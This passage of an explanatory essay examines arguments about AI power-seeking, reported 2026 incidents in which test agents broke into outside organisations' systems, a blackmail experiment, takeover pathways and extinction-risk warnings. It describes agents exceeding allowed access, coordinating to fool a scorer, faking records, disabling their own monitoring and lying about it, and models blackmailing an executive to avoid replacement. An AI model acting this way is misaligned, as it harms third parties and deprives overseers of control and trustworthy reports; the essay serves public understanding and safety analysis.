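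The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases much of his criticism on that last point. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two values produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of swaps that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, counting the reward assignments that favour avoiding shutdown gives little evidence about which assignments training will produce.

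Thorstad also shows that counting states can give absurd results. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. The agent now has more options there than anywhere else, so by the same theorem most reward assignments favour entering the network. Either this gives designers an easy way to make AI harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

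Another objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would require too much sacrifice and probably fail. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes this point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) with the example of an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Collecting resources or improving its own intelligence would only delay the delivery. Russell's robot presses its button because doing so does not reduce its reward. If pressing took time, and the delay reduced the reward by more than 0.01, the coffee robot would leave the person alone too.

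Gallow then supposes that an AI system's desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and calculates which choices they would favour. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping the system's present desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival or gathering resources as such. A bias towards more choices need not lead it to disempower people, since that could also remove options, such as trading with them. But a bias towards keeping present desires is awkward for LeCun, whose main safeguard is that people can change a machine's objective. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

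Most of these critics accept a weaker form of instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may not predict much about what an agent will do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, which seek power without trying to destroy every rival, partly because they may care a little about the people in rival countries. Thorstad likewise points out that he wants his salary but wouldn't rob a bank. To argue from the usefulness of power to a takeover, one must also show that an AI system would want power enough to accept the consequences for people.

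### Goals learned from people

The coffee robot has an objective that somebody wrote, and it calculates the expected reward of each action. A language model has no such objective, only tendencies learned from human text and feedback. When asked to fetch coffee, it can draw on a great deal of writing in which nobody thinks getting coffee justifies disabling a person.

Thorstad tried this with an example from one of Russell's books, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. He asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with that single aim. It suggested sensible research strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused on moral grounds.

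This answers the version of Russell's worry in which a machine takes an instruction too literally because it has no idea what people care about. But Thorstad tested what the model said about an imaginary case. An agent with tools that meets an obstacle during a long task may not act on everything it could say in a conversation. Developers also reward agents for results that a program can check, and the check may leave out something important. In an earlier experiment that Thorstad mentions, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can therefore bring back the problem of the incomplete objective, even though nobody writes down the agent's goals.

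Dario Amodei thinks the simple theory of power-seeking wrongly assumes a machine with one narrow goal. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from their training text, and that later training probably selects among them. This makes the coffee robot a worse model of present systems. It also weakens the claim that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve, since models learned from text in which people, who were shaped by evolution, wrote about wanting to live and to rule.

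In *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, the blogger chorrocks argues that a model that resists shutdown in a test has no drive to survive and is only completing a familiar science-fiction plot. That may well be correct, but the distinction offers little protection when an agent has access to real computers, because the agent could still copy itself to another machine in imitation of a robot in a story.

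The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks competition between AI companies already subjects their systems to a kind of natural selection. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* replies that the process is closer to breeding domestic animals, because developers decide which systems to keep and prefer friendly, obedient ones. Breeding for obedience probably makes a dangerous drive less likely, but dogs and horses still struggle when in danger, so selection for friendliness has not removed their instinct to survive.

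### What is left of the no-drive claim

LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence alone does not make a machine seek power. An AI system may never seek it if its task is limited, power is hard for it to gain, and its values treat harm to people as bad. This is a good reply to the *Terminator* films, but it doesn't establish the article's conclusion that the robots "will remain under our command", because a machine can resist people simply to finish a task they gave it.

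In 2019 LeCun also told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said that systems learned in advance and then carried out their task, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could come up with new strategies in the real world. That was a fair description then, but AI agents now work out their own approach to software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun has not changed his mind about the danger. Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that he blames the recent cases of rogue agents on poor oversight and badly designed containment.

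## The rogue-agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Meta reported a case of its own in August, and OpenAI published more in the autumn. Unlike the imaginary robot Russell and LeCun had argued about, these were real systems, and in some cases investigators could read what the agents had written to themselves before acting.

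### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. It wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from helping with serious hacking. It also did not monitor the agents' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts.

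Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other in a storage service they all used. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

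OpenAI said at first that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found a different motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face to look for files that would show them how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

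Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it, although many agents noted that it was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, and paused. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the runs, including those of all the known coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says nobody knows why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The company detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models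 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages on a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board, and they restarted the tests. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

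Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack and paused some of its training. It also tested the missing safeguards and found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT models could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

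### Claude in three organisations' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them had ended with Claude inside the real systems of three organisations. Claude's task in each was to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic had kept the models' safety training but removed the filters and monitoring that it uses with customers.

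| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public site | Decided that it was still in a simulation | The software ran on 15 real systems, and Claude entered a security company's network |
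| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the company was real and stopped | Unauthorised access to the application |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then dropped this objection, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that someone had staged the scene. The public site's security system removed the software after about an hour.

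The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Fortune's headline was *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). But the connection was open, so Claude did not have to break out of anything, and Anthropic says that no model deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. This seems fair for the internal research model, because it acted on a false belief that Anthropic had given it and stopped when it found out the truth.

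The Opus 4.7 runs fit that description less well. In all four, the model recognised that it was inside a real company's systems but did not stop for that reason. A human security tester who discovered this would be expected to stop and call the client. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but it warns that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. It temporarily halted some AI training and tightened its security, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

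### Disclosures in the autumn

In a similar case, one of Meta's models found ways around another company's digital security, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is more worrying, because the government could not respond to a breach it had not been told about.

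In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). People had removed the safeguards in the July tests, but here the agents did it themselves. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were only trying too hard to finish their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Even the benign explanation is uncomfortable, because it would mean the agents behaved like the coffee robot, except that the obstacle was a monitor rather than a person.

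### The count of 1,664 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory had recorded 1,664 real-world incidents in 2026 by the time of its summer analysis. More than 300 were from July, nearly twice as many as in June.

An incident qualifies if there is clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as an agent lying to its user or getting around a rule that a person must approve its actions. One agent inserted fake messages from its user into a conversation and then told the user they were genuine. Another, working for a member of an Australian gym, removed a different member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. It later apologised but couldn't restore the other person's position.

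Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that the cases come from posts on the social network X, mostly by software developers describing their own work. The observatory thinks its total is too low, and it probably is, because someone has to notice the behaviour, recognise that it matters and post about it. But each post is one person's account of what an agent did, and the observatory usually cannot repeat the event to find out whether a badly worded instruction caused it.

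The count also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they performed. Suppose developers gave agents 100 million tasks in June and reported 160 incidents, then gave them 200 million in July and reported 320. Reports would have doubled while the rate stayed at 1.6 per million. Publicity could also have increased the number of reports. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, after which developers with disobedient agents had more reason to post about them.

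Most of the incidents caused no significant harm, but the observatory reports that a growing share involve more serious deception or misalignment. The growing share is better evidence of a change than the total number of incidents, because heavier use of agents would not by itself raise the share. However, the share could also have grown because people became more likely to post alarming cases.

The newspaper columnist Steven Greenhut wrote that the observatory's report reads like the scene in *The Terminator* just before Skynet becomes self-aware. He nevertheless advises calm in *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (R Street Institute, 2026), arguing that every technology has good and bad sides and that legislators couldn't control AI anyway. Legislators' inability to control AI is an odd reason to be calm about it. A gym agent that cheats for its user does, however,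 resemble an overeager assistant more than Skynet.

### A blackmail experiment and its critics

Unlike a collection of posts, an experiment can repeat the same situation many times and change one thing. The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic and outside researchers tested 16 models from several companies. A model handled email for a fictional firm and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair.

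Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the plan to replace the model and the conflict between its goal and the firm's plans, the models hardly ever tried blackmail. Telling the models not to endanger people or exploit personal affairs reduced blackmail but did not end it.

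The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96% does not predict how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The researchers knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This difference weakens the idea that models were simply acting out a villain's role because they believed they were being tested, though what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

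Anthropic later reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 resorts to blackmail in this test. Better training may be the reason, but newer models are also better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A perfect score on a famous test is therefore only moderate evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

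A group at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported that apes were composing sentences, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of AI scheming: striking anecdotes, too few comparison conditions, little theory about what scheming is, and a habit of describing models as if they had human desires. They call for better experiments and do not conclude that the danger is imaginary.

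*Agentic Misalignment* withstands some of these criticisms because it counted outcomes and included a comparison without the conflict. It is more open to the complaint that its situations were artificial. That complaint applies less to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody scripted 700 agents to join forces.

The warning about human language still applies to the attack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 471*, wrote that agents would "strategically sacrifice themselves" for the collective. Wijk and colleagues describe agents running experiments that could ruin their own tasks, but the agents recruiting them looked for those with little of their working budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. An agent sacrifices little by giving up a task that has already failed. But many agents did help others when they gained nothing from it, which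 purely selfish score-seeking would not explain.

### Two explanations

LeCun thinks the incidents show bad engineering. In an October interview with Fortune, reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he called them "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies run agents. He also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

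He has good evidence for the first part. Claude went through a connection that two companies had failed to notice, and OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, left its monitors off and then missed signs for weeks. The hundredfold difference OpenAI measured also suggests that ordinary precautions would have prevented a lot.

LeCun's claim about what the agents had been asked to do is wrong for the Hugging Face incident. Each agent was told to use one specified flaw and that other approaches would fail. No one asked the agents to contact each other or to attack an outside company, and some wrote that they were not allowed to. His description is more accurate for Claude, whose instructions did not limit where it could look for the flag.

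Yoshua Bengio describes the same events as agents "lying, cheating and coordinating", and thinks training encourages such behaviour. The R Street Institute quotes him as saying that models learn from human approval, and so learn to tell people what they want to hear. That explains flattery better than it explains the break-in, where the agents were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer. But OpenAI found evidence for his broader claim that training encourages such behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training models to work in teams.

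Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, and training explains why they were trying to get out. LeCun's remedy would work as long as people can build an environment that agents can't break out of. In July, agents escaped OpenAI's environment by finding previously unknown flaws, so engineers would have to improve containment as quickly as models get better at finding flaws. OpenAI is now also trying to change the agents' behaviour by rewarding them for reporting an impossible task or stopping safely.

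### The distance from a takeover

The agents in these cases never held decisive power. Hugging Face locked them out, OpenAI rebuilt its systems and cancelled the stolen credentials, and a package site automatically deleted Claude's software. The attack on Hugging Face faded when most of the runs ended. To take over, agents would have to keep running when people wanted them to stop, stay hidden or be too strong to remove, and control something people can't do without.

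Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues (2026) judged in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, before the incidents, that AI systems showed early signs of some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one. The report drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts. Veiga quotes its description of the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

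METR studied a smaller first step that it calls a rogue deployment, in which agents run inside an AI company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report concluded that agents of that period could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make one that would survive a serious effort to remove it. The message board that OpenAI's agents built and rebuilt over the following months looks much like a small rogue deployment.

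Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's three investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the route she has in mind, agents hide inside an AI company, win over later, more capable models, and gain control of the company first. She expects agents to be capable of starting such a hidden deployment within about six months. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that most of the usual routes from there to control of the world, such as armies of robots or stolen nuclear weapons, would not be available that soon. The reader then took Cotra's clarified view to be that the hidden deployment could come within six months, but not the takeover.

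Her percentage is an intuition, since there are no milestones to measure against, and the second half may be much harder than the first. Agents that break into an unsuspecting company would still have to keep control of its computers after the staff, the police and the electricity supplier found out. But the July agents cooperated better than most people expected, and they had begun to conceal what they did. In at least 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked some entries. These were small tests, and according to the agents' notes the aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, but the same technique would work on people who rely on the records. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

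This is also why Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, thinks the companies' rush to strengthen containment is not enough. She argues that the companies' ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. The timing supports her argument, since Anthropic took three months to find its earliest incident and OpenAI's alarm came after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

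In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company's August report that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based on Anthropic's own document. The company could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

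A risk that is low because models have limited abilities does not stay low by itself when the time horizon of the best models doubles every few months. In November, after seeing far more of Anthropic's internal data, METR again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

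## The extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two senior colleagues replied that AI might indeed kill everyone, and four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. By then Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

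### What the researchers wrote

Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

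He gave no probability of extinction. His most quoted sentence was about AI's own developers, who in his words "earnestly believe" that their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", a qualification that appears near the top of a Sky News report on the website of the radio station Gaydio. He was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself, but he did not explain how such a system would wipe people out, as GDN Online notes.

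Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, replied in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. He wrote that the plan, as far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. Such a plan can fail each time one system aligns the next. If each step had a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in six steps would be about 11%.

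### Amodei's six to twelve months

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He argued that a more capable swarm with "a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that such agents might be able to seize "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months by building a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

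This forecast of what agents could do holds only if they improve quickly, training leaves them as misaligned as those of July, and somebody runs them without adequate containment. Quick improvement is plausible. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in twelve. The other two conditions depend largely on the companies, and OpenAI's tests suggested that its usual safeguards made an attack more than 100 times less likely.

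Amodei also wrote that the July agents had sacrificed themselves for the group, a claim that the investigators' evidence supports only weakly.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that experts doubted a botnet could take over the internet. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with different equipment and software, so no single flaw gives an attacker access to all of them. But an attacker can do a lot of damage with a small part of it. The Mirai botnet of 2016 had about 600,000 devices at its peak, many of them cameras and home routers, and its attack on one company made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many Americans for hours. The costliest malware so far, NotPetya in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, while Amodei had in mind at least $200 billion.

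His twelve months end in September 2027. If no such botnet has appeared by then, he may still have been right about what agents could do, since the companies might have prevented it. Tests on isolated copies of real networks would be better evidence of what agents can do than the absence of a disaster.

### From posts to headlines

The statements differ in outcome, period and certainty.

| Person | What might happen | By when | Probability given |
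|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone, in the view of the people building it | End of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | The next few years | None |
| Amodei | A more capable swarm takes over the internet | 6 to 12 months | None |

None of the three Anthropic researchers wrote that there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, but readers of the coverage could easily have concluded that they had. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three accurately but opens by saying that AI could destroy humans "this decade", whereas Hubinger wrote about the next decade, which runs to 2036. If the risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%. Hubinger would presumably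 put less of the risk in the early years, because he considers present models low-risk.

Other outlets made smaller changes. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the words "more than". 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), which at least six local American radio stations ran, replaced the decade with "soon". The Italian headline of Corriere del Ticino's *Amodei* (2026) said AI could seize the whole internet within a year, but left out the condition about misalignment. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave only the early end of Amodei's range, "as soon as six months from now". The headline of *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) kept the full range.

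Hubinger himself used the phrase "kill all humans", though AI researchers often blame journalists for alarming language about AI. The headlines mainly changed his warning by omitting its dates and conditions.

### What a figure of 10% rests on

Hubinger's figure can only express how strongly he expects the event, because there are no earlier superintelligences to count. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain, by contrast, can check how often it rained after similar mornings. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that the public hears such a number as an expert measurement. He argues that epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic had past outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from, while people who forecast extinction by AI have no data or model. He wants researchers to describe the danger without a number.

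Gold is right that the figure has no track record behind it. But "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another, and a number at least shows how far two people disagree. Some people also show how they arrived at theirs. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

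1. Building AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage (65%).
5. This continues until people have permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

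Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Raising each by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13%, and lowering each by ten points gives less than 2%. Two people who differ only moderately at every step can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight. By the following year, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an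 outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. AI Impacts put the two questions to different groups, and the gap suggests that wording alone can double the estimate.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The medians were again 5% and 10%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so Hubinger's probability was not unusual, but his deadline was unusually short. The median was 5% when the question specified the next hundred years, and he gave more than twice that for a period of ten years. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and they may have differed from the rest.

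Skilled forecasters gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. But both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Superforecasters expected it to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and experts in about 2030, but it reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to distrust their low extinction figures, though it does not show that the higher ones are correct.

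All these surveys predate the agents of 2026. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Their signatures don't show how likely they think extinction is. The famous estimates aren't comparable with each other either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Amodei. Hinton was estimating the chance of extinction, while Amodei meant the chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include a permanent dictatorship with billions of survivors.

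The risk also depends on how people respond to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If companies and governments slow down because of Hubinger's 10% estimate, the chance of disaster may fall, and the world's survival would not show that he had been wrong.

### The replies

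Some people simply dismissed the warnings. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI wiping out humanity nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". He was hardly neutral, since the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere, as The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports.

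In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of agent, and that Hubinger cannot mean AI in general. This kind of agent has hacking tools, a model without its usual filters, few checks on its actions and days to run without supervision. Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents without anyone fearing a revolt. Newport thinks the companies could stop developing the dangerous kind while losing almost no revenue, and he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own.

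This describes the July attack well and shows how much of that danger people had chosen to create. But companies remove the filters to find out what a model can do, and if they stopped, they would lose a way to discover dangerous abilities before release. A system can also cause trouble without meeting all of Newport's conditions. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in the autumn, for example, were following routine instructions. Hubinger had also called the risk from present models low, so Newport was answering a different worry. The two actually disagree about whether today's methods can lead to superintelligence, and mathematical results like those of autumn 2026 make it harder to be confident that they can't.

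In a column advising calm about Terminators, Steven Greenhut argued more generally that every technology has good and bad sides. An alternative to the takeover story is that people will use AI against other people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes both people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Alignment would not prevent the first, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do what a terrorist wants. Someone who rejects every story about rebellious machines may therefore still think a mass killing with AI is quite likely.

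Other researchers took the warning further. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Gold's objection that Coxon and Hubinger each have less than a decade of professional experience does not apply to Hinton. Christiano's change of mind is also more informative than another warning from someone who had always expected the worst.

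### Whether the warnings were marketing

One of the critics' two accusations of self-interest was that frightening claims make a product sound powerful and so raise a company's value. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suspected that some of the talk was "PR and marketing". But the talk also put her off, and in the same interview she pleaded with investors not to buy shares in a company with such values.

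This accusation fits Coxon poorly. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company of the same recklessness. He also wrote that executives soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound more afraid in public than in private. Axios reporters who had talked with dozens of insiders for months also found them increasingly frightened.

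Hubinger and Marks stayed in their jobs, so they had more to gain from Anthropic's success. Marks said people keep building something they fear because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build it first. The second reason is consistent with sincere fear, since stopping alone may not reduce the danger if a company expects a less careful rival to build the same system. But every company in the race can use this reasoning to justify continuing, and none can easily test it. Coxon called entering the race a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch (The Washington Times, 2026).

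Sincere people can also be wrong together. People concerned about AI founded Anthropic, and it attracts employees who share that concern. Its senior staff may be more worried because they know more, or because the most worried people joined early and stayed.

The second accusation was that the companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. The Daily Wire, a conservative American site, presented Coxon's campaign as a pitch for government regulation. He did want regulation, but it is hard to see how a man leaving the industry would profit from it. The accusation fits Amodei better. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic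 committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies.

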